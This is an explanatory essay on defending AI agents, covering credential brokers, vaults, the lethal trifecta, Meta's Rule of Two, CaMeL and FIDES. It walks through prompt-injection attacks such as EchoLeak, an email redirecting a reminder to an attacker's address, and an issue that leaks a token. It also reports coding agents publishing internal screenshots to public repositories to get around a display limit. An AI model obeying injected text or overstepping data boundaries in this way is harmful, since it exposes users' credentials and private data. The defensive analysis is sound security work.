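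The assistant's payment tool reads the variable as usual and puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header. The request leaves the sandbox through the broker, which changes one line:

```
sent by the tool:      Authorization: Bearer placeholder-81c4
received by the bank:  Authorization: Bearer [the real key]
```

An ordinary proxy can't make this change to an encrypted web request because it forwards the data without decrypting it. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents explains that the broker has to decrypt the request, edit it and encrypt it again for the bank. The administrator must therefore install the broker's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the broker as the other end of the connection. A custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and contacts the bank itself avoids the decryption, but someone has to write it.

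Before adding the key, the broker checks where the request is going. OpenAI's documentation describes one list of hosts the sandbox may connect to and another of which of those hosts may receive the secret. For example, the assistant might need to download exchange rates from a public website, but that site should never receive the bank key. varlock's broker also verifies the host's identity against public certificate authorities and refuses to add a secret to an unencrypted connection. If instructions injected through an email make the assistant send its key to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

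The broker also needs a rule for which parts of the request to edit. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, because agents often build the request body from the content they are working on. An attacker could get the assistant to write the placeholder into the reference field of a payment. If the broker edited the body, it would replace the placeholder with the real key, and anyone who could read the bank's payment record would see the key.

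When the bank replies, the broker searches the response for the key before passing it to the sandbox. For developers' custom secrets, Docker's broker checks the headers and body for the original value and three common encodings, and masks any match. The payment tool receives a normal confirmation.

Under this arrangement, an attacker who manipulates the agent through text gets the same placeholder as one who runs code, provided the code runs inside the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the arrangement's use for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found twelve API keys, including a GitHub token, in one agent's command-line settings file. In the new design, a container beside each agent acts as a broker, holding the keys and making authenticated requests for the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot read the keys but can still ask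 the broker to make requests, so the possible damage depends on which requests the broker forwards.

### Checking the request as well as the destination

A basic broker adds the key to any request for the right host. CapSeal, the system that Jin and colleagues built, first requires the agent to ask permission for one kind of action. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in the current session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. The invoice assistant's handle might cover only requests that create a payment at one address of the bank's interface.

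When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that the session is active and that the request isn't a copy of an earlier one. It then compares the method, host and path with what the handle permits, and rejects any authorization header the agent supplies. It also checks that the body has the expected structure before the request goes out. CapSeal therefore combines credential isolation with per-call authorization.

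Designs differ widely in how they handle remote logins over SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine. Docker lets sandboxed programs request signatures that prove the user's identity from a signing service on the host. The programs can't copy the private key, so this counts as credential isolation, but they can request as many signatures as they like. Jin and colleagues consider that too much power for an agent. CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself, accepts only commands that fit an approved template, and checks the remote machine's identity. To use it, developers have to change any workflows that depend on the signing service.

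Jin and colleagues used scripted attempts at theft and misuse to compare CapSeal, which uses a broker, with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. The API key leaked in every web-request trial with the direct systems and in none with CapSeal. The SSH key didn't leak from any system. The misuse test couldn't show whether the broker helped, because none of the three systems allowed any out-of-scope actions. All legitimate requests succeeded, and CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request. Speed is therefore a poor reason to avoid a broker, at least when it runs on the same machine.

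Docker, GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI already offer credential brokers for agents, although *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* lists them as an open research direction. The basic design works well enough for commercial products, and the remaining research problems are mainly in controlling what the broker returns to the agent.

### Access built into a resource or kept in a vault

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes two ways the company's hosted agent product works without giving the agent a placeholder. In an earlier version, the harness, the credentials and the model's code shared one container, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach because it did not want to rely on narrow scopes alone.

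Anthropic sets up access to git, the system developers use to store and share code, at the start of each session. Its software uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connect that copy to the original repository. The agent can then download and upload changes with ordinary git commands without handling the token. Developers who use this approach need to check where the token is stored, because if they include it in the remote repository's address, git saves it in a plain-text settings file that the agent can read.

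For other tools, Anthropic stores OAuth tokens in a vault, a separate service for secrets. The model calls an MCP tool through a proxy, which receives a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses this session token to fetch the right credentials from the vault, then calls the outside service. Even the harness never receives the credentials, so a bug in the harness or its logs cannot expose them.

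GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar split for agents that run in automated workflows. The agent runs in one container, a gateway in another container holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a third component holds the key for the language model. GitHub says the agent has "zero access to secrets". This was harder to achieve for coding agents than for simple assistants, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other files from the machine they run on. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected locations behind empty folders.

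### Keys that never leave the hardware

A vault hides a secret from the agent, but the secret is still a bearer credential. Ganesan proposes the Agent Authenticator, a design that avoids shared secrets. It works like a passkey, which lets a person log in to a website with a key held in their phone or computer.

For each service, secure hardware creates a private key that it never releases and a public key that the service stores. The authenticator, a program that runs outside the agent's control, handles the login. The service sends a fresh random challenge, the hardware signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The signature also covers the service's address, which the harness takes from the live connection. An attacker who directs the agent to a fake bank site therefore cannot collect a signature that the real bank would accept, even if the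 agent fails to detect the fake.

The user sets the agent's permissions in advance by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions and gives an expiry date. The authenticator signs only what the mandate allows, and it prompts the user to approve each especially risky action.

After login, the service issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key through an OAuth extension called DPoP. Each request must include both the token and a new signature from that key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a simpler version with a broker of about 160 lines of code that binds each token to its holder. Replaying a stolen token worked in the ordinary setup but failed with the broker. The test ran in a purpose-built simulation, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how it would perform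 in a large company.

Nobody has yet built the full Agent Authenticator, and services would have to accept its signatures before it could replace their API keys. On most desktop operating systems, the authenticator also can't reliably identify which program is asking for a signature, so malicious code running as the same user might get a request signed without having access to the key. Ganesan would rely on human approval to stop the most dangerous of those requests.

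### The Corvic test

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own vault-based broker, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account. The vault stores each external service as a connector, a record of the service's address, its secret and the header that carries the secret. Code that the agent runs receives only the connector's name.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments with ordinary Python code inside the product's sandbox. One used a connector for GitHub and the other used one for FRED, an economic database. The experiments included 16 checks in total, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of each check before running it.

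| What the checks covered | Checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the credential only for the configured host | 5 | 5 |
| Environment variables | 2 | 2 |
| Files and mounted folders | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping the credential from other hosts | 2 | 2 |
| Whether calling code can see the credential | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the cloud provider's own credentials | 2 | 2 |
| A permitted request that should work | 1 | 1 |

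The permitted request to GitHub succeeded and returned the account's identity, although the code had supplied no credential. Without this result, a sandbox with no working network connection could have passed many of the other checks. The code found no secrets in its 20 environment variables or in twelve common locations for credential files. It also inspected a request to GitHub before sending it and found no authorization header, so the vault must have added the header later.

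Kenney and colleagues also sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. A request to OpenAI's API, sent while the GitHub connector was attached, correctly failed for lack of authentication. Requests for the cloud provider's own credentials timed out after six seconds.

The FRED connector failed with an HTTP 400 error because it put the key in the authorization header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so all 16 checks could still pass. The error exposed no secret, but only the GitHub connector provides evidence that the system can be both usable and secure.

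The checks ran as code, so the results don't depend on a model's resistance to injection. In that respect, the test is more demanding than asking a chatbot for its key. But the test is a small set of fixed checks by people with an interest in the outcome, and no outside attacker searched for a way around the vault. Kenney and colleagues call the result a functional evaluation rather than a certification.

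They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
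| Connector with too much privilege | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Badly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

The developers assigned these scores by their own judgement, not from the experiments. The scores are more believable where they show the vault's limits. The score for a connector with too much privilege falls only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't change what a service lets a token do. The score for prompt injection falls further, to 12, but injected text can still influence which actions the agent chooses.

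### Where a secret can still get out

A broker can control which host receives a credential but not what that host does with it. Some error messages and debugging pages repeat the headers of the request that caused them, including the key. Docker searches the reply for the key but warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the key across several fields or transform it in a way the broker doesn't recognise.

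varlock's broker has a wider gap. It doesn't search compressed replies or replies larger than two megabytes, and the program making the request can ask for compression. An attacker who controls that program can therefore always get a reply that the broker won't search. For requests carrying custom secrets, Docker's broker returns an error when it receives a partial reply or an encoding it can't read, which is safer but breaks some legitimate downloads. varlock's advice is to give a secret only to hosts that can be trusted not to send it back. The Corvic test did not cover this problem, because the three services that repeated its requests were not hosts the vault would give a key to.

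Some services return new credentials, such as a login endpoint that exchanges a long-lived secret for a session token. Anthropic's vault replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox unmasked and the agent can read it. Anthropic tells developers to perform the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker's broker can handle some of these exchanges outside the sandbox.

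Placeholders also fail when a program has to compute something from the secret. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require each request to carry a signature computed with the secret key. A program in the sandbox would compute the signature from the placeholder, and Amazon would reject the request. OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the whole operation.

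The list of approved hosts is only useful if someone fills it in. Anthropic's vault lets developers leave it unrestricted, but Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network rules are then the only limit on where the secret can go. Even with a good list, an approved host might redirect a request to a different host, or an attacker might point an approved host's name to a different machine. Kenney and colleagues tested neither case. Checking the host's certificate, as varlock does, should stop the attacker who redirects the name, because the new machine would need a valid certificate for the bank.

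Where the broker runs matters as much as how it edits requests. By default, varlock runs as the same user as the agent. According to its documentation, a determined agent could start a process outside the broker and fetch the secrets from their original source. In this setup, the placeholder protects against accidents and simple attacks, but not against an attacker who can run code. Stopping that attacker requires a sandbox, a container or another machine as the boundary between the agent and the secrets.

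Removing credentials from replies does little to hinder an agent, because it never needs to see its key. Roy considered using a broker to build the physics program, but found that the compiler's error messages quote lines from the protected files, and the agent needs those messages to fix its code. Private data is also hard to withhold, because the agent often has to read it to do its job.

### Whether there are really two controls

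A critic might say that credential isolation is the same thing as least privilege, because reading a secret is itself a privilege. The invoice assistant needs the bank to receive the key but doesn't need to see the key itself, so strict least privilege would already forbid the assistant from reading it. Kenney and colleagues give this view some support by describing the separation of agents from credentials as an old idea applied to a new component and tracing it to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles.

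The critic is right about the definition, but a company still has to build separate controls for what an agent can do and what it can see. The bank enforces the scope of a token, and a program between the agent and its tools enforces rules on each payment. Neither can stop a command inside the sandbox from printing an environment variable that contains a key. Preventing that requires a boundary around the sandbox and a broker outside it, but these don't limit the size of a payment. A company can withdraw most other privileges by refusing the next call, but once an agent has read a key, someone has to revoke the key.

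The tests also differ, since Alhindi counted how many attacks succeeded when an agent could call only certain functions, while Kenney and colleagues searched a sandbox for a key. An agent could pass either test and fail the other. Corvic's threat scores show the same distinction. The score for finding a credential in the running environment falls from 20 to 4, while the score for an over-privileged connector barely changes.

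GitHub lists keeping secrets from agents and checking what agents write as separate principles, because a manipulated agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issue reports. Its workflows therefore hold back everything an agent writes until the agent finishes. Separate software then removes any kind of change the workflow's author didn't allow and limits the number of changes, for example to three proposed code changes per run.

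## Private data that an agent has to read

A broker can keep the bank key hidden from the invoice assistant, because the assistant doesn't need to see the key to make any of its decisions. But the assistant has to read the amount and due date on a supplier's invoice to decide what to pay.

A stolen key does harm through the access it grants, so narrowing the key's scope limits the damage and revoking the key ends it. When an agent leaks a customer's medical history, the disclosure itself is the harm, and nobody can undo it. Leaks of private data are also harder to detect. Software can find a key by searching for an exact string, but a diagnosis is still private after an agent has summarized or translated it.

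Limiting what an agent can do and limiting what it can see require separate mechanisms for credentials, but the two overlap for private data. An agent with permission to search a mailbox can also see the messages it finds. An assistant allowed to search only the invoices folder has less authority and less to leak, but it may miss something useful in another folder. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between privacy and agency, because more access usually lets an agent do its task better.

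Some private data can be treated like a credential. The invoice assistant needs a supplier's account number only to put it in a payment order, so a program could copy the number from the company's records without showing it to the model. But an assistant that answers suppliers' complaints has to read them.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and company files. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with private documents. The instructions made it put private details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

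The attacker never obtained a credential. Copilot was allowed to read the documents because the employee was, so a broker that hid every key from Copilot would not have stopped the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it.

Attacks like this are common. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since April 2023. Vendors quickly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route by which the data got out.

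### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can steal data from any agent that has all three. In EchoLeak, the three were the company's files, the attacker's email, and the image address.

Least privilege considers whether a task needs each permission, which can miss the danger of combining them. An email assistant may have good reasons to search old messages, read new ones from strangers and send replies, but together these permissions could let an attacker steal private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a designer can remove whichever the task needs least.

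Of the three ingredients, a way to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, and so can a link that the user clicks. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients, as GitHub's MCP server did. Users who connect several MCP servers to one agent may create the combination themselves, and then no single vendor can fix it.

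The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An attacker who gets the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account does serious harm without stealing any data.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

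- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three and can't be split into sessions that each start with an empty context, the agent should not work on its own. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with three hypothetical agents.

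| Agent | Property it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Acting freely | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't make up web addresses to visit |
| Web research assistant | Private data | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted input | A filter checks who wrote the data before the agent reads it |

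Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but designers then have to decide which systems are sensitive before they can apply the rule.

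The rule also treats each property as something an agent either has or lacks. An assistant that can look up one supplier and an assistant that can read every customer's file both have access to private data, but a leak from the second would be far worse. Kim and colleagues instead treat the trustworthiness of inputs, the sensitivity of data and the power to act as separate scales, and risk grows with an agent's freedom on each. This approach describes real agents better, but it doesn't show developers how much freedom is too much.

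Many useful agents need all three properties. The invoice assistant reads email from strangers, has access to supplier records and makes payments, so the rule requires a person to approve its payments. Meta warns that people may confirm warnings without reading them, and that approval works badly for agents that run in the background. Meta also says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

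An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Its context may still contain an attacker's instructions from the web, so the switch protects the internal data only if nothing later restores the agent's ability to communicate.

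### Disclosure without an attacker

Agents also disclose private data when nobody is attacking them. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that developers' coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The developers worked at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI laboratory and several Fortune 500 companies.

In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to change something on a screen and show reviewers that the change worked. People can attach screenshots to a proposed code change on GitHub's website, but the agents worked from the command line, where that feature wasn't available. Many of them put the images in a public repository instead and linked to them.

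An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees fixed an internal billing screen, then created a public repository in the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this upload method as a reusable skill within a week. They published more than a thousand images and screen recordings, and some of these revealed features that the vendor had not yet released. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

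Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. The agent noted that GitHub can't display images from a private repository in the description of a code change, so it created a public repository to get around this. In its written reasoning, the agent considered how to make the images visible to reviewers but didn't mention that everyone else would see them too.

Glow sells security software for the computers that such agents run on, and it did not name the organisations. But the method of the leak is easy to check, and the laboratory test shows that a capable recent model can cause such a leak without being manipulated.

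The Rule of Two would not have prevented these leaks, because it allows an agent to have private data and a way to communicate as long as it reads nothing untrusted. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A broker that checked only the destination would probably have failed too, since GitHub hosts both the private code and the public repositories. Least privilege fits the problem better, because a token that worked only for the company's repositories would have blocked most of the uploads. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under an employee's own username. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that security teams configure agents so that they can't work unattended.

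### Withholding records and extracting fields

The simplest way to reduce what an agent can leak is to give it fewer records. When the invoice assistant looks up a purchase order, the lookup tool can return only that order, without the rest of the supplier's history. OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a broader restriction, a "logged out mode" in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. Willison approves of this mode but worries that the logged-in alternative leaves users to judge which sites are safe.

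Withholding records works only if someone can tell in advance which ones the task needs. When the task needs a document, a separate program can read it and pass on a few fixed fields. For an invoice, these might be the supplier's number, the amount and the due date. The assistant never sees the rest of the document, including any private remarks. This also protects the assistant from malicious instructions in the document, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only a date.

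A free-text field, such as a description of the goods, can still contain an instruction. Even a strict field guarantees only the form of a value, so an account number must also match the company's records.

### Two models instead of one

Fixed fields don't suit tasks such as summarizing a message, which require a language model to read the text. Willison proposed a design for such tasks in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can have the software display `$email-summary-1` to the user without seeing the summary itself.

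The private text therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send it anywhere. But that model can still influence what the tools do. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can plant text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the change.

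### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL is the DeepMind researchers' solution. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?",
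                                message, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An attacker has written the latest email, which claims that Bob's new address is eve@evil.com. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email, so the attacker can't influence which steps it chooses.
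2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It tags `message` as untrusted, because anyone can send the user an email.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns Eve's address. The interpreter accepts the answer because it has the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags `address` as untrusted too, because it came from `message`.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. Eve's address isn't one the user has approved, so CaMeL asks the user what to do.

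With the earlier design, the reminder would have gone to Eve. If the email had instead told the assistant to forward the whole inbox, nothing would have happened, because the program has no step that forwards anything.

The tags can also record who may read a value. A policy can then stop the assistant from emailing anything derived from a private file to someone who isn't allowed to see that file. Copilot lacked this protection in EchoLeak. To prevent that attack, the policy would also have to cover images and links in the answer.

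Willison notes another privacy benefit. The privileged model needs to be powerful because it writes the program, but the quarantined model can be smaller and may be able to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never receive the user's emails.

But somebody has to write and update the policies, and a policy that is too strict will constantly interrupt the user. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users who get many approval requests may start to accept them all.

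### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, and 195 of 629 (31%) during attacks. SecureClaw, a competing defence that keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 of the 97 and 356 of the 629.

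These numbers probably make CaMeL look worse than it is, because SecureClaw's developers ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL to fit their setup. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty for using CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but Ilia Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, co-wrote the paper. The paper also notes that CaMeL needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before any tool has run. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, so results depend heavily on whether testers add them.

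Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents in which a coordinating agent passes parts of a task to specialists. They divided AgentDojo's tools among the specialists and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
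| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL doesn't mean the model is immune, because the benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks. The tests also ran without policies on tool calls, so they measure only the benefit of fixing the program in advance, and the false address in the example above would have got through.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may continue to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

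Most of the failures happened because CaMeL can only follow paths that the privileged model planned before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can read a tool's output and take another step if it needs one. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinating agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

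This is a serious limitation for open-ended requests such as Shi and colleagues' to-do list, whose steps are in an email that the privileged model isn't allowed to read. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks were much more successful on requests like this, where the user lets whatever the agent reads determine its actions. So CaMeL is hardest to use on the tasks where agents most need protection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses related designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, a limitation their inventors openly accept.

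Tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen are also difficult to plan in advance, because the privileged model has to prepare for every window or error message that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for these tasks, and the resulting programs needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

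### How private data escapes from a team of protected agents

The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all exploited handoffs between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this using a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

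The database agent and the coordinator both treat the planted line as data, so their programs don't change. But the coordinator then includes the summary, which still contains the planted line, in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted line and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

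The researchers fixed this by having agents send instructions and data separately. For example, the coordinator might tell the messaging agent to send the attached text to the attached recipient, and that agent's privileged model sees only that sentence. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attacks succeeded on any of the five models, but the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

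This doesn't close one gap in CaMeL's tagging. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter never runs the line that changes the value, and it may leave `urgent` tagged as trusted even though its value depends on the email. An attacker could use this gap to pass a small amount of information or influence a later step.

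### Labelling everything the agent has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks where data came from but lets the agent choose its next step after seeing earlier results. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the model reads a piece of data, its labels apply to the model's whole context, because anything the model writes afterwards might depend on what it read. Software outside the model checks these labels before each tool call.

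If the invoice assistant read a supplier's email, its context would become untrusted, and a policy could then block payments for the rest of the session. Reading a payroll file would make the context confidential, and the assistant could no longer write to anyone outside the company.

The drawback is that restrictions accumulate, so one email from a stranger can block every important action that follows, including legitimate ones. FIDES reduces this problem by storing tool results under a name, as in the dual-model design, so that the context keeps its old label until the model needs to read them. A quarantined model can also answer a narrow question about the stored text, such as whether an invoice is overdue, and a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker very little influence over the agent.

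Christodorescu and colleagues point out that both FIDES and CaMeL depend on tools whose effects are clear. A policy can restrict a tool that sends email, but it can't do much to restrict a tool that clicks at a point on the screen, because the same click might send a message or close a window.

Labels also can't determine which disclosures are acceptable. If a supplier asks whether an invoice has been paid, the assistant's reply has to include some of the company's payment data. A policy could let each supplier see its own records. But if the assistant had read two suppliers' records before writing the reply, the labels would allow it to go only to people with access to both sets of records. An employee would then have to check that the reply revealed nothing about the other supplier.

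## Where least privilege fails without credential isolation

An agent often has to read private data, but it rarely has to read a credential. If a company leaves a credential where the agent can read it anyway, careful limits on the agent's tools may do little good. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An attacker who manipulates an agent can make it output anything it can read.
2. A bearer credential works for whoever holds it, from any machine.
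3. Limits on an agent's tools apply only to requests that go through those tools.

An attacker who extracts a bearer credential from an agent can use it elsewhere, where the limits on the agent's tools don't apply. The possible damage then depends on what the service lets the credential do, which may be far more than the tools allow.

An attacker may be able to make an agent reveal anything it can read, including anything its commands can read, although a well-trained model will often refuse to reveal a key. The attacker also needs a way to receive the output, but most useful agents write something that outsiders can see.

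### A bug-sorting agent with a 90-day token

Suppose a software project on GitHub uses an agent to sort issues, which are bug reports that anyone can file. The agent has one tool for reading issues and another for posting comments. A checker outside the model records every call and allows at most ten comments per session, only on the issue the agent is handling. Each session ends after ten minutes.

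The comment tool runs a command that reads a repository token from the environment variable `REPO_TOKEN`. The developers use the same token for other jobs, so it can also change the project's code. It lasts 90 days.

A stranger files an issue asking for a reply that contains the text `$REPO_TOKEN`. The model writes the comment, and the checker allows it because it is on the right issue. Unless the tool's author guarded against this, the shell replaces the variable's name with its value before posting the comment. Anyone can then read the token on a public page, even though the model never saw it. Correcting the tool would prevent this leak, but Roy's fifteen routes to a protected file suggest that other ways to leak the token would remain.

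The stranger copies the token to another computer, where only some of the limits still apply.

| Limit | Enforced by | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the token | GitHub | Still applies |
| Expiry after 90 days | GitHub | Still applies |
| Comments only on the current issue | Checker | Lost |
| Ten comments per session | Checker | Lost |
| Record of every call | Checker | Lost |
| End of the session after ten minutes | Harness | Lost |

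GitHub keeps its own log, but Ganesan notes that services can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses, so the log would show the thief's changes under the developer's name. If the token was new, the thief could use it for almost 13,000 times as long as the session would have lasted.

An attacker who steals the agent's token can use it from an ordinary script, avoiding the risk that the model will refuse a harmful request.

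A token that could only read issues and post comments would have greatly limited the damage, because the thief could not have changed the code. But the thief could still have posted under the project's name on every issue for three months, and the checker would not have detected any of those posts.

### What a narrow scope assumes

Anthropic considered giving its hosted agents narrowly scoped tokens, because an attacker with an agent's tokens could start "fresh, unrestricted sessions" and delegate work to them. It objects that choosing a narrow scope means assuming what the model can't do with a limited token. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

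However capable a model is, it can't change code with a token that lacks permission to do so. But a scope is a list of permitted operations, and whoever chooses it has to predict what those operations make possible together. For example, a token might only allow creating branches, which are separate copies of the code that don't affect the released product. If a build server automatically tests every new branch, anyone with the token can run code on that server, which may hold more powerful keys. A more capable model is more likely to find such a path.

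Credential isolation keeps each request subject to the checks around the agent, and the requests stop when the session ends. It doesn't remove this problem, since a manipulated agent could still create the same branch through a broker.

A breach at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, began with a read-only key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) explains that the company had given the key to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure supplier, so that the two could share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Greig (2026) reports that Fireworks had suffered two breaches in October 2026 (*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

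The limits on the key's access worked throughout, but a few of the session records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's business software and found more credentials there, including some that users had sent to the support team. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. As many as 5,000 users may have received one during the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them.

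The chain of events supports Anthropic's point, even though Cursor does not describe any manipulation of an agent. Permission to read old session records sounds harmless, but it exposes any key stored in them.

### Thefts from agents and developers' machines

Real incidents rarely test the argument cleanly, because most victims had neither control. The closest match to the bug-sorting agent is Comment and Control, a 2026 attack that Ganesan summarizes. An attacker wrote instructions in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Several coding agents running automatically on build servers followed the instructions and leaked the repository's secrets through the code-hosting site itself.

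Credential isolation was missing because the secrets were in the agents' environment. Least privilege was probably incomplete too, because Ganesan's proposed remedy includes denying code-review agents permission to read secrets, which they don't need for that work.

In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, attackers published malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a tool for building software. Code in the packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. It also started AI command-line tools that the developers had installed and used them to search for secrets. Least privilege and credential isolation were both missing, because the AI tools could search for keys and any local program could read them on disk. Restricting the AI tools would not have protected the keys, since the malicious code could read the same files itself. The keys needed to be behind a boundary that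 the code could not cross.

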